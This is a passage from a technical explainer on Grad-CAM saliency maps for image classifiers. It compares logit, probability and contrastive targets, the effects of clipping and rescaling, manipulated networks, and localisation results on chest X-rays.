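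Taking the logarithm of the probability does not solve the problem. It removes the $p_c$ in front of the brackets, but the difference inside them still shrinks. The probability and its logarithm also give the same Grad-CAM map after rescaling, which explains why Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between the two maps in their VGG-19 example.

The log-odds avoid the shrinking factor:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=y_c-\log\sum_{j\ne c}e^{y_j}.$$

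The gradient is $\nabla y_c$ minus a weighted average of the rival classes' gradients. Each rival's weight is its share of the probability that does not belong to c. After rescaling, the map equals the probability map in exact arithmetic, but software can compute it directly from the logits.

Cai instead proposes ReST, which adds the logit and the log-probability. This keeps the map from vanishing, and it removed the boxer from the tiger-cat map. But it restores some of the shared evidence. In the bird example, ReST gives the body 6 and the wing mark 1.27, so the body remains much brighter. When the network is very confident, the log-probability contributes almost nothing, so ReST becomes the ordinary logit map.

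### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, even if the amount varies from image to image. But the gradient of that amount affects a Grad-CAM map computed from a logit.

In the bird example, subtracting three times the body's value from both logits lowers them from 7 and 6 to 1 and 0 but leaves the probabilities at 0.73 and 0.27. In the map for c's logit, the body falls from 6 to 0, while the wing mark stays at 1. The original and modified networks make identical predictions for every image, yet their logit maps suggest that only the original relies on the body.

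Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed this on a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of the final pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the network's probabilities unchanged. In their examples, which included a football and a dog, the maps computed from logits moved to the top-left corner, while those computed from probabilities stayed the same.

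The position of the bright spot is puzzling because, under Grad-CAM's formula, this modification adds the same amount to every channel weight. It should brighten every area where the layer is strongly active, not just the corner. A method that weights each cell separately, such as HiResCAM, would produce a bright corner more directly. The published maps may come from a variant of Grad-CAM, or the corner may happen to be very active in those photographs. The point about logit gradients holds in either case.

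Srinivas and Fleuret, who introduced FullGrad, make the same point more generally in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Adding the same arbitrary function to every logit can give the logits' gradients any structure without changing the training loss. They ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful when the loss doesn't require it. The way networks learn their final weights partly explains this, as well as some of the DiffGradCAM results below.

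### Earlier contrastive methods

The c-MWP method, which Selvaraju and colleagues compared with Grad-CAM in 2016, already had a contrastive step that subtracted evidence for other classes.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They found that in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the LRP maps for the top three classes were almost identical, and so was a map for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. They attribute this to the networks' ReLUs and max pooling, which determine which pixels can receive relevance, regardless of the class.

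One solution is to build an opposite class, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra", and subtract its map from the "zebra" map. The opposite class can be built by combining all the other classes or by reversing the sign of the final-layer weights for "zebra". Pixels that stand out in both maps, such as strong edges, then largely cancel.

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon et al., 2020) adapts Grad-CAM to questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?" For an image that the network classifies as P, the method computes the training loss with Q as the target label and uses the gradient of that loss to weight the channels. When the network is confident in P, this gradient is close to $\nabla y_P-\nabla y_Q$, the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

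In their example, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the body of a spoonbill. When they asked why the network had not chosen "flamingo", the map highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. But most comparisons were less informative. For "bull mastiff", the maps for most of the 999 alternatives in ImageNet highlighted the same region, the dog's face. The map for "boxer", a similar breed, highlighted the snout.

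These results are illustrations and do not measure how often the contrast finds the feature that the network used.

### Weighting the rivals by their scores

Wang and Wang looked at how to combine the rivals when there are more than two classes. They identified problems with two simple approaches:

- Subtracting the mean of the rivals' maps treats a close competitor and a hopeless one equally.
- Subtracting only the nearest rival's map ignores all other classes. The maps for the top two classes are then exact negatives of each other before the ReLU.

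One proposal weights each rival class by its share of the remaining probability. This is provably equivalent to explaining the softmax probability, so it needs no new algorithm. The weighting also gives the gradient of the log-odds.

To test it, they fine-tuned VGG-16 on five collections with many similar classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They chose images where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, so that the decision was not too one-sided. For each of the top two classes, they kept the areas that the map marked as positive, blurred the rest and ran the network again.

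Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on the CUB-200 bird dataset. The table shows the average probability of each class relative to the other class in the top two.

| Study | Class | Original image | Areas from logit map | Areas from probability map |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wang and Wang | Most likely | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
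| Wang and Wang | Second | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Second | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The logit and probability maps differ most for the second class. The logit map mostly kept evidence that also supported the leading class, so blurring the rest of the image did not reverse the decision on average. The probability map kept areas that favoured the second class over the leading one.

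Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main numbers but had some trouble repeating the work. They found an error in the equation for one experiment, and the original authors told them that the image changes were three times as large as published. Their heatmaps also had much larger negative areas, probably because the two teams displayed the maps differently.

They also object that the test scores maps by how much they change a class's probability, so a map computed from the probability should do well almost by construction. The result is evidence that the two targets identify different areas, but it does not show that probability maps are better for every purpose.

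The contrast also matters less when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on images whose second class had a probability below 0.1. When they kept the positive areas, the leading class had a relative probability of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the probability map. The choice of images may partly explain this similarity, since the average started at 0.985 and had little room to rise. When they kept only the negative areas, the results still differed between the maps, falling to 0.442 with the logit map and 0.351 with the probability map.

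### Finer-CAM

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, return to a direct comparison with similar classes. Their target score is

$$y_c-\gamma y_d,$$

where $\gamma$ is the subtraction strength. At zero, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM, and at 1 it explains the full difference between the two logits. By default, they use 0.6 and average the results for the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU.

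When the head is pooled and linear, classes with similar classifier weights get similar Grad-CAM maps, which is the motivation for Finer-CAM. The Finer-CAM paper shows this for two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps highlight the body for both species, while Finer-CAM highlights the wing.

They tested the method on five datasets of similar classes, using a linear classifier on top of CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images and captions. Their main measure, the relative confidence drop, is how much the probability of the explained class fell when they hid the brightest 5% of the map's pixels, minus the fall for the most similar class. A larger value means the hidden pixels mattered more to the explained class than to the similar one. On some of the datasets, they also measured localisation, the share of the map's brightness inside the box around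 the object.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Localisation, Grad-CAM | Localisation, Finer-CAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds-525 | 95.3% | 0.174 | 0.192 | – | – |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 58.4% | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Cars | 64.9% | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 53.9% | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| FishVista | 64.6% | 0.177 | 0.193 | – | – |

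The relative drop improved on every dataset, but only by 0.005 to 0.018. Localisation improved most on CUB-200, and by less than 0.01 on cars and aircraft. Scores barely changed in the usual removal test, which tracks only the explained class. On that test, Finer-CAM scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on Birds-525 (0.076 against 0.079, where lower is better), slightly worse on FishVista (0.039 against 0.037), and the same on the other datasets.

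The relative drop also favours a method that compares the same two classes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using only the second most likely class as the rival directly optimises this measure. On Birds-525, that version scored 0.198, and the default, which averages three rivals, scored 0.192. Using only the fourth most likely class gave 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM.

The localisation results don't show whether the map covers the distinguishing mark. The boxes surround the whole bird, car or aircraft, so a map that highlights less background can score better even if it still highlights the wrong part of the object.

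The default subtraction strength of 0.6 is a compromise. The relative drop peaked at 0.8, but stronger subtraction also concentrates the map on smaller details. At 0.6, a large shared feature can remain brighter than the one that distinguishes the classes, as the bird example shows.

With DINOv2, a different vision transformer, Finer-CAM again improved Grad-CAM's relative drop on all five datasets. However, adding the same subtraction to Score-CAM worsened its result on Birds-525 from 0.042 to 0.036. The method also often gave poor maps when the classifier's prediction was wrong. This seriously limits its use for investigating mistakes, especially with classifiers that are right only 54–65% of the time on four of the five datasets.

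### Why subtracting the average rival may change nothing

*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compares three ways to summarize the other classes' logits before subtracting them from the target class's logit: their mean, their maximum and a log-sum-exp average that gives more weight to high scores. The log-sum-exp version equals the target class's log-odds plus a constant, so it has the same gradient as Wang and Wang's weighted contrast.

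On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers measured the mean squared difference between each contrastive map and the ordinary Grad-CAM map, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The difference was below 0.001 on all four networks for the mean-of-rivals version, but ranged from 0.031 on ConvNeXt-Tiny to 0.094 on Inception-v3 for the nearest-rival version.

Wang and Wang had also noticed that subtracting the mean changes very little. They suggest that positive and negative evidence from different rivals cancels, and that dividing by the number of rivals, 199 in their case, shrinks what remains. The cancellation matters more, because division alone cannot make the mean small. If the body had a weight of 3 for all 199 rivals, the mean would still be 3.

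Training helps explain the cancellation. For an ordinary softmax classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit $j$ is $p_j-t_j$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $t_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero across the classes, so each update to the final layer under ordinary gradient descent raises some classes' weights and lowers others by the same total amount. The average weight across classes therefore stays near its small random starting value, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls it closer to zero.

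If the average across all $C$ classes is zero, the average rival's logit gradient is $-\nabla y_c/(C-1)$. Subtracting it gives

$$\nabla y_c+\frac{\nabla y_c}{C-1}=\frac{C}{C-1}\nabla y_c.$$

With 1,000 classes, this multiplies the original gradient by about 1.001, and rescaling removes this small change. Normal training does little to create a large component in the final layer that all classes share, which also helps explain why ordinary logit maps look meaningful.

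The nearest rival is chosen for its similarity to the target class, so subtracting its logit can remove shared evidence that subtracting the mean logit leaves in. Suppose c and d, two of 1,000 classes, have the same large positive weight for a blue body, and no other class has a large one. The mean weight for the body among c's rivals is then close to zero, so subtracting the mean logit leaves the body almost as bright as before. Subtracting d's logit removes the body completely.

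A mean contrast can therefore cancel evidence that all classes share, but not evidence that only a few similar classes share. Piland and colleagues consider its close match to Grad-CAM an advantage because it can replace the original method without changing normal maps. But this close match also means that a mean contrast does not solve the problem of the two birds.

The paper explains the importance of the correct logit by claiming that its gradient equals the negative sum of the gradients of all the other logits, because softmax outputs add up to 1. The gradients of the probabilities must add up to zero for this reason, but logits have no such constraint. In the bird example, the body's gradient is 3 for both classes, so the gradients don't cancel. The logit gradients may nearly cancel in a normally trained network, but this results from training, and an attacker can change it.

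### Networks trained to produce misleading maps

Piland and colleagues tested such an attack. They trained networks to classify images correctly while producing maps that highlighted the edges. On a 7×7 map, their target pattern marked 28 of the 49 cells.

Their first task was to distinguish real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones, such as printed images and textured contact lenses. DenseNet classifiers trained to highlight the edges averaged 97.7% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for classifiers trained to highlight areas that people had marked as useful. In the published example, Grad-CAM showed the misleading edge pattern, while the contrastive maps highlighted relevant parts of the eye.

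They then fine-tuned four ImageNet networks with the same misleading target for one pass through the training data. For 5,000 photographs, they measured how much this changed the maps, using the mean squared difference between maps from the original and manipulated networks.

| Target or method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grad-CAM, one logit | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
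| Minus mean rival | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Minus nearest rival | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Minus log-sum-exp of rivals | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Grad-CAM++, one logit | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

Subtracting the mean of the rival classes reduced the change by more than half on DenseNet, ResNet and Inception, but not on ConvNeXt. Fine-tuning probably changed the logit maps partly by adding a similar component to every class, which the subtraction removed. The ConvNeXt result suggests that this cannot explain every successful manipulation.

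Grad-CAM++ used a single logit, yet its maps changed less than those from all three contrastive versions of Grad-CAM on DenseNet and Inception, so a method can resist this attack without a contrastive target. Resistance doesn't establish that a map is faithful, since a map that didn't depend on the network would never change and would get a perfect score of zero. Fine-tuning may also have changed the evidence that the networks used, in which case a faithful map should change too.

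*DiffCAM* (2025) is a separate method despite its similar name. It compares an image with a chosen group of reference images instead of subtracting the logits of rival classes.

### When one logit is the right target

A network that labels everything in a photograph may give "dog", "car" and "tree" separate yes-or-no outputs, all of which can be correct at once. Each label's probability, $p=1/(1+e^{-y})$, depends only on its own logit $y$ and has gradient $p(1-p)\nabla y$. The logit and the probability therefore give the same map after rescaling, although the probability's gradient can vanish when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

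The same is true of a two-class network with a single output, whose logit already compares "yes" with "no". Wang and Wang show that if the network has two softmax outputs instead, the equivalent target is the difference between them.

A single logit can also be useful for showing all the support for a class, including features shared with other classes, for example when outlining a whole bird. Wang and Wang found that logit maps located objects better, while probability maps showed more of the differences between classes.

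*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests explanations on networks with planted triggers. In its tests, CAM-type methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities. The better score to explain therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to find the object or the evidence behind a decision.

For a softmax network, "all the support for a class" still has no unique value, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the support without changing any prediction. Subtracting the mean logit removes this ambiguity. This should barely change the map on a normally trained network with many classes, so it is a quick check for an unusually large shared component.

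### What a contrastive map hides

Removing shared evidence can make an essential feature disappear from the map. Suppose the bird example had a third class, "frog", with a logit of 4 that came entirely from the pond in the background. The network would still choose c, whose logit is 7. Covering the bird's body would lower c to 1 and d to 0, so the network would choose "frog". Yet the map for c minus d would be blank over the body, because the body does not help to separate the two birds.

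A probability map includes the comparison with the frog but gives it little weight. Here, class d has 88% of the rivals' probability and the frog has 12%. The log-odds map has a value of 0.72 over the body and 1 over the wing mark. The body therefore appears in the map again, but the map still does not show that covering the body would change the answer from a bird to a frog.

The choice of rival can also change which part of the object is brightest. For one yellow bird in the Finer-CAM paper, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, while comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back. Each contrastive map compares the explained class with a particular rival, so its label needs to name both.

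An absent feature can matter too. In the bird example, if d's wing mark had been present, d's logit would have risen to 7 and tied with c's. But the wing mark's channel has zero activation, so it adds nothing to the map, whichever score supplies the gradient.

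## Evidence against a class, and what clipping and rescaling remove

For any class, Grad-CAM's last steps are to clip the map's negative values to zero and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1. Clipping removes the regions that lowered the class score, so the map cannot explain a decision that depended on them. Rescaling removes the absolute strength of the remaining support.

### How a cell can matter and still be blank

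Suppose a network with a pooled, linear head scores a scan for the class "malignant". One cell of the final feature map contains a lump, where a channel that responds to irregular edges adds 2 to the logit and a channel that responds to smooth capsules subtracts 3. Another cell contains bright specks, which add 1. With no constant term, the logit is $2-3+1=0$.

The lump's cell sums to −1, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the map shows only the specks. But removing the irregular edge would lower the logit to −2, and removing the capsule would raise it to 3.

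Removing the ReLU would only partly help, because the map would show the lump's net effect of −1 but not that the lump also contained the strongest evidence for the class. The gradients are correct here, unlike in the earlier examples where averaging cancelled evidence within one channel.

Clipping each channel before summing, as LayerCAM does, would make the lump the brightest cell. Cai argues that the ReLU belongs after the sum, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM put it, because a cell should be highlighted only if its total contribution is positive.

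Overlap of this kind is common in some networks. In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) studied three convolutional networks with unusually large filters. They drew one map from the channels with positive weights for the correct class and another from those with negative weights, then measured how often a box around each map matched the object.

| Network | ImageNet, positive channels | ImageNet, negative channels | Birds, positive channels | Birds, negative channels |
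|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ConvNeXt | 61.0% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| SLaK | 55.5% | 54.5% | 66.6% | 65.7% |
| RepLKNet | 60.1% | 7.4% | 79.0% | 30.9% |

In ConvNeXt and SLaK, the channels that counted against the correct class located the object about as well as those that counted for it. An ordinary Grad-CAM map from these networks shows only what remains after the two groups partly cancel.

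If the weighted sum is negative in every cell, the ReLU leaves a blank map. Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues (2021) found this for some images in *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System*, where they trained a small network to read Devanagari and Latin characters. They trace it to the final layer's weights, whose mean was slightly below zero after training. Averaging the weights over a channel reduces their random variation but keeps the negative mean, which makes a negative sum more likely. Multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, produced maps for images on which Grad-CAM had failed.

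### What the original ablation measured

When Selvaraju and colleagues removed the ReLU, top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This large increase supports clipping when the goal is to draw a box around an object. Both figures came from one crop of each image, whereas their main result of 56.51% came from ten.

The localisation test doesn't show whether clipping is faithful, because a map that correctly showed opposing evidence outside the bounding box would count as an error.

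When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every gradient with its absolute value in the same test, the error was 58.19%, slightly lower than standard Grad-CAM's. This version treats evidence against the class as evidence for it, but it can still find the object because, as they note, most ImageNet photographs contain only one class.

Much of the 15-point gap may also come from rescaling. The boxes enclosed cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and a negative cell falls below that cutoff whether or not the ReLU has set it to zero. Clipping should therefore barely affect the box, unless the software first applies min-max scaling, which maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. In a map that runs from −0.1 to 0.4, for example, this scaling moves a neutral cell from 0 to $0.1/0.5=0.2$, which is above the cutoff, so the box can grow to cover most of the picture.

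Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, observed this in practice. Most of their raw CAM maps had a negative minimum, and an unusually low minimum brightened the whole background. Dividing by the maximum instead, which keeps zero at zero, raised CAM's average localisation score by only 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets. But they chose the best cutoff for each method, and a brighter background would do much more harm with a fixed cutoff of 15%.

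Tests that keep only the highlighted region have a different bias, toward maps of supporting evidence. The *Grad-CAM++* paper reports that allowing negative gradients into its channel weights made its maps perform worse than Grad-CAM's on such a test. But the test measures how much of the class score survives, so a map gets no credit for showing evidence against the class.

### Maps from negated gradients

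The original paper also offers a way to see opposing evidence. Reversing the sign of every gradient reverses every channel weight, so the map becomes

$$L^c_{\text{against}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big).$$

Negating the gradients in Grad-CAM produces a map of the cells with negative values, which the ordinary map sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues call this map a counterfactual explanation because removing the regions it highlights should make the network more confident in the class.

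In the opening tiger-cat example, the weighted sum for "boxer" was −0.5 over the pointed ears and 0.5 in each cell of striped fur. The ordinary map shows only the fur, and the negated map shows only the ears. Covering the ears would raise the boxer logit from 0.5 to 1 and lower the tiger-cat logit from 1.5 to 0.5, changing the network's prediction from tiger cat to boxer.

Negating the gradients does not undo cancellation between channels. In the scan with the lump, the negated map would have a value of 1 over the lump and would not show the irregular edge.

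In a softmax network, the sign of a contribution can also mislead. As the two-bird example showed, a change shared by every class can alter a logit map without altering the predictions. Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that such a change can turn positive contributions negative. For instance, subtracting 4 from both species' weights for the blue body changes the body's contribution to c's logit from 6 to −2, so the ReLU removes it from the map. A contrastive target avoids this problem.

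Oh and Noh instead train a second head with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and compute the map from those outputs. With Grad-CAM, this raised top-1 localisation accuracy on VGG-16 from 37.0% to 44.7%, but slightly lowered it on ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. The map also explains the new head rather than the original one, which still makes the decision.

### Classes defined by absence

Some classes have no feature to highlight. A network might call a scan normal simply because it finds no tumour. Let $T$ be the pooled value of a tumour channel, and suppose the logit is

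$$y_{\text{normal}}=b-2T.$$

On a healthy scan, $T$ is zero and the logit equals the constant $b$, which isn't tied to any location, so the map is blank. On a scan with a tumour, the tumour lowers the logit, so the map cells covering the tumour have negative values. The ReLU sets these values to zero, and the map is blank again.

A real network may also learn positive signs of healthy tissue, such as an even texture, and its map for "normal" can then highlight much of the scan. But a blank map is not necessarily a fault.

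*What is Missing?* (2026) points out that if the absence of a feature is evidence for a class, images of that class usually don't contain the feature, so maps of those images cannot show it. The paper proposes computing the class's map on images of other classes instead. A map for "normal" on a tumour scan can then show the tumour as negative evidence, as long as negative values are not clipped. Because attribution methods are noisy, the paper warns that a negative region does not by itself prove that the network uses the feature's absence.

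### Cancers that a network read as normal

In *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules*, Dahes (2025) trained networks to label mammograms as normal, benign or malignant. A modified ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 96.5% accuracy but confidently classified some cancers as normal. Dahes reports that the Grad-CAM maps for these images showed "no relevant activation at all" and says this "blindness" explains the failure.

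That conclusion depends on which class the maps explained, and Dahes does not specify it. The paper describes Grad-CAM as showing the regions that most influenced the prediction, which suggests the predicted class, "normal". A map for "malignant" would be answering a different question. There are at least four possible causes:

| Possible cause | Class explained | What an unclipped map of the logit would show |
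|---|---|---|
| The network chose "normal" because it found too little sign of disease | Normal | Values near zero, or negative values over the lesion |
| Evidence against cancer outweighed evidence for it | Malignant | Negative values over the lesion |
| The gradient of the probability had vanished | Either | A visible pattern where the published map had none |
| The network barely responded to the lesion | Malignant | Values near zero over the lesion |

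Only the last of these is blindness in the ordinary sense. But a value near zero could also come from strong channels that cancel each other, and telling the two apart requires looking at the channels separately.

The vanishing gradient is plausible because the network ends in a softmax and its mistakes were confident. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) tested Grad-CAM on 12,525 ImageNet photographs and found that dark maps appeared when the output probability was close to 1. For a picture of guitar picks that VGG-19 classified with a probability of 100%, the map was too faint to see. It is unclear whether Dahes used probabilities or logits, so the vanishing gradient is one of several possible explanations.

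### How rescaling hides the strength of a map

If one map has a maximum of 8 and another has the same pattern with a maximum of 0.008, dividing each by its own maximum makes them identical. The user cannot tell that one class had a thousand times as much support at its strongest point.

After clipping and rescaling, the colours have no fixed meaning. In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) could describe a CAM value only as a feature's value before pooling and softmax, relative to the largest value in the same image. They also object that a clipped cell gets a value of zero even if changing it would change the prediction. Their alternative, CALM, trains the network so that each cell's value is the probability that the evidence was there and the class was correct. This gives the values a clear meaning, but it requires a new network and lowers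 classification accuracy.

Rescaling also distorts the map when one value is extreme. If one cell has a value of 100 and the others range from 1 to 5, the others fall in the bottom 5% of the colour range. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, an outlier can make everything else look about equally important.

After rescaling, the brightness of a very weak map depends on an arbitrary tiny constant, such as $10^{-8}$, that programs often add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a map whose values span $10^{-6}$ reaches 99% of full brightness, while one that spans $10^{-10}$ reaches only 1% and looks blank, as if it contained no evidence.

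### The dog in the airliner

A rescaled Grad-CAM map can highlight an object even when the network assigns its class almost no probability. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise, designed to fool VGG-16, to a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network then classified the picture as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to $1.1\times10^{-20}$, but Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog.

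They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. It was robust in the sense that it still located the dog, but the boxer map doesn't show that the network had classified the picture as an airliner. The two probabilities imply that the airliner logit was about 46 higher than the boxer logit. Each map shows where the evidence for one class lies, and rescaling makes the map look equally convincing however far that class scored below the top one.

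The map may still be faithful to the boxer logit, because the noise could have greatly raised the airliner logit while leaving the network's response to the dog mostly intact. But it would be a mistake to read the map as an explanation of the decision.

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) takes a harsher view, arguing that if a map reliably explained a decision, an attack would mainly change the regions the map highlights. In the paper's example, the changes were not concentrated in Grad-CAM's bright region, and the paper concludes that the map did not represent how the network worked. This conclusion goes too far, because an attack can alter any pixels where small changes shift the scores, including background pixels that had little to do with the original decision.

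In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) attacked five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, by adjusting pixels to increase the classification error. The regions Grad-CAM highlighted shifted consistently in all five. The airliner picture is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM maps are robust in general, and a map that moves when the network's decision changes may be more faithful than one that doesn't.

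### What to display instead

A better display keeps the sign and uses one scale for all the classes under comparison. For the tiger cat and the boxer, this changes the picture considerably:

| Class | Logit | Usual map: ears | Usual map: each fur cell | Signed map, common scale: ears | Signed map, common scale: each fur cell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiger cat | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
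| Boxer | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the usual boxer map, the fur looks as decisive for "boxer" as the ears are for "tiger cat". When both maps use the same scale, the fur is half as strong as the ears, and the ears visibly count against "boxer".

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, use a similar approach for images of diseased and damaged grain. They divide all of a method's maps by the 99th percentile of the values across the whole set, so that a few outliers don't set the scale. Their colours run from red (negative) through white (zero) to green (positive). Min-max scaling would move zero away from white, so the colours would no longer reliably show whether a value was positive or negative.

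Raw values can differ greatly between networks, layers and methods, so a common scale makes sense only for maps that share all three. The colour bar should therefore show the unscaled values. Each map should have its class's logit and probability beside it, because even a strong raw map can belong to a class that scored 46 points below the top class.

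## Medical images and other complex data

A signed map on a common scale still assumes that the evidence for a class has a place, and that evidence in different cells simply adds up. For a photograph of one cat, this is close enough. It is less true of a chest X-ray with several findings, a CT scan with hundreds of slices or a picture of a sound. Each kind of complexity runs into one of Grad-CAM's choices:

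| What makes the data complex | What the map loses | Choice responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Several findings or copies close together | Separate areas merge into one blob | Grid |
| Thin or scattered signs | The outline, and often the position | Grid |
| Diffuse signs | The weaker parts, which fade next to the peak | Rescaling |
| Evidence in a relation between objects | The relation itself | Layer, and the use of a single gradient |
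| Volumes, or slides cut into patches | Which slice or patch the score depended on | Averaging |
| Axes that are not spatial | The different meaning of the same pattern in different rows | Averaging and grid |

### Crowded scenes and relations between objects

In an aerial photograph at 30 cm per pixel, a car covers about 15×6 pixels, less than a tenth of one cell in a 7×7 grid over a 224×224 image. A bright cell over a car park can't show which cars the network responded to, or how many.

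A finer grid would help with the cars, but not with evidence that depends on a combination of features. Suppose a network labels a photograph "riding" using one channel for people and one for horses, whose pooled values $P$ and $H$ are both 2. One possible head computes $P\times H=4$, and another computes $2P+2H=8$. The gradient for each channel is 2 in both heads, so their Grad-CAM maps are identical. But removing the horse reduces the first score to 0 and only halves the second. Grad-CAM misses this difference because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

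A standard ResNet has a linear head, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The network must therefore combine information about the person and the horse before the head, in a cell whose receptive field covers both. The Grad-CAM map highlights that cell, which may lie over the person, over the horse or between them.

The same difficulty arises in medicine. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest. They recognise a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, partly by the absence of normal lung texture near the edge. If a network used either sign, there would be no single bright object for Grad-CAM to highlight.

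### Ten findings on chest X-rays

Chest X-ray classifiers usually have a separate yes-or-no output for each finding, so a single logit is a reasonable target for Grad-CAM. Shared evidence is therefore less of a problem than it was for bird species, and the size and shape of the finding matter more.

The clearest measurements come from CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten findings, from fluid around the lungs to implanted devices. The study compared seven explanation methods with human experts on 668 test images from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently outlined the same findings to measure how closely experts agree.

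The researchers used a brightness threshold to turn each heatmap into an outline, then measured the outline's IoU with the reference. They also used the pointing game, in which the three radiologists competed by marking one point for each finding. The main comparison left out images where the network had missed the finding, so these misses did not lower the maps' scores.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, ahead of Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion and two other methods. But its IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' on average, and its pointing-game score was 29.4% below theirs. It did worst on lung lesions, where the gaps were 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for the pointing game.

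Grad-CAM localized implanted devices, such as pacemakers and catheters, poorly even though the network detected them well. The network's AUROC for devices, which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with a device scores higher than one without, was 0.969. But Grad-CAM's IoU was only 0.163, and the peak of its heatmap fell on a device just 35.5% of the time.

Grad-CAM's outlines matched the reference better than the radiologists' did for two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, Grad-CAM's IoU was 128.1% higher than the radiologists'. Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists in the pointing game on any finding, so the gap probably reflects how hard it is to tell where a consolidation ends.

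### Size, shape and confidence

The researchers then asked which properties of a finding went with a poor map. They scaled each property from 0 for its lowest value to 1 for its highest and fitted a separate line for each:

| Property of the finding | Change in Grad-CAM's IoU from lowest to highest |
|---|---:|
| Size | +0.566 |
| Elongation | −0.425 |
| Irregular shape | −0.256 |
| Number of separate areas | −0.115 (not significant after correction) |

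Some of the size effect is unavoidable, since any broad blob overlaps more with a large target than with a small one. But the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists also widened for small, elongated and irregular findings, which is harder to explain by blob size alone. The separate fits cannot establish whether elongation itself matters or whether elongated findings also tend to be small.

The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid limits how precisely it can locate findings. They describe a 14×14 map stretched over an X-ray of about 2000×2000 pixels, so that each cell covers a block of roughly 143×143. DenseNet-121 normally produces only a 10×10 grid from the 320×320 images they used, so the actual cells may have been larger. They also saw by eye that Grad-CAM covered several separate areas with one large blob, although the number of areas had no clear effect on IoU.

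They found that maps were better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings, and suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use in those cases. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because for this analysis they blanked every map whose predicted probability fell below a chosen level, which set its IoU to zero whenever the finding was present. In the pointing game, which did not use this step, higher confidence was associated with better results for only four of the ten findings.

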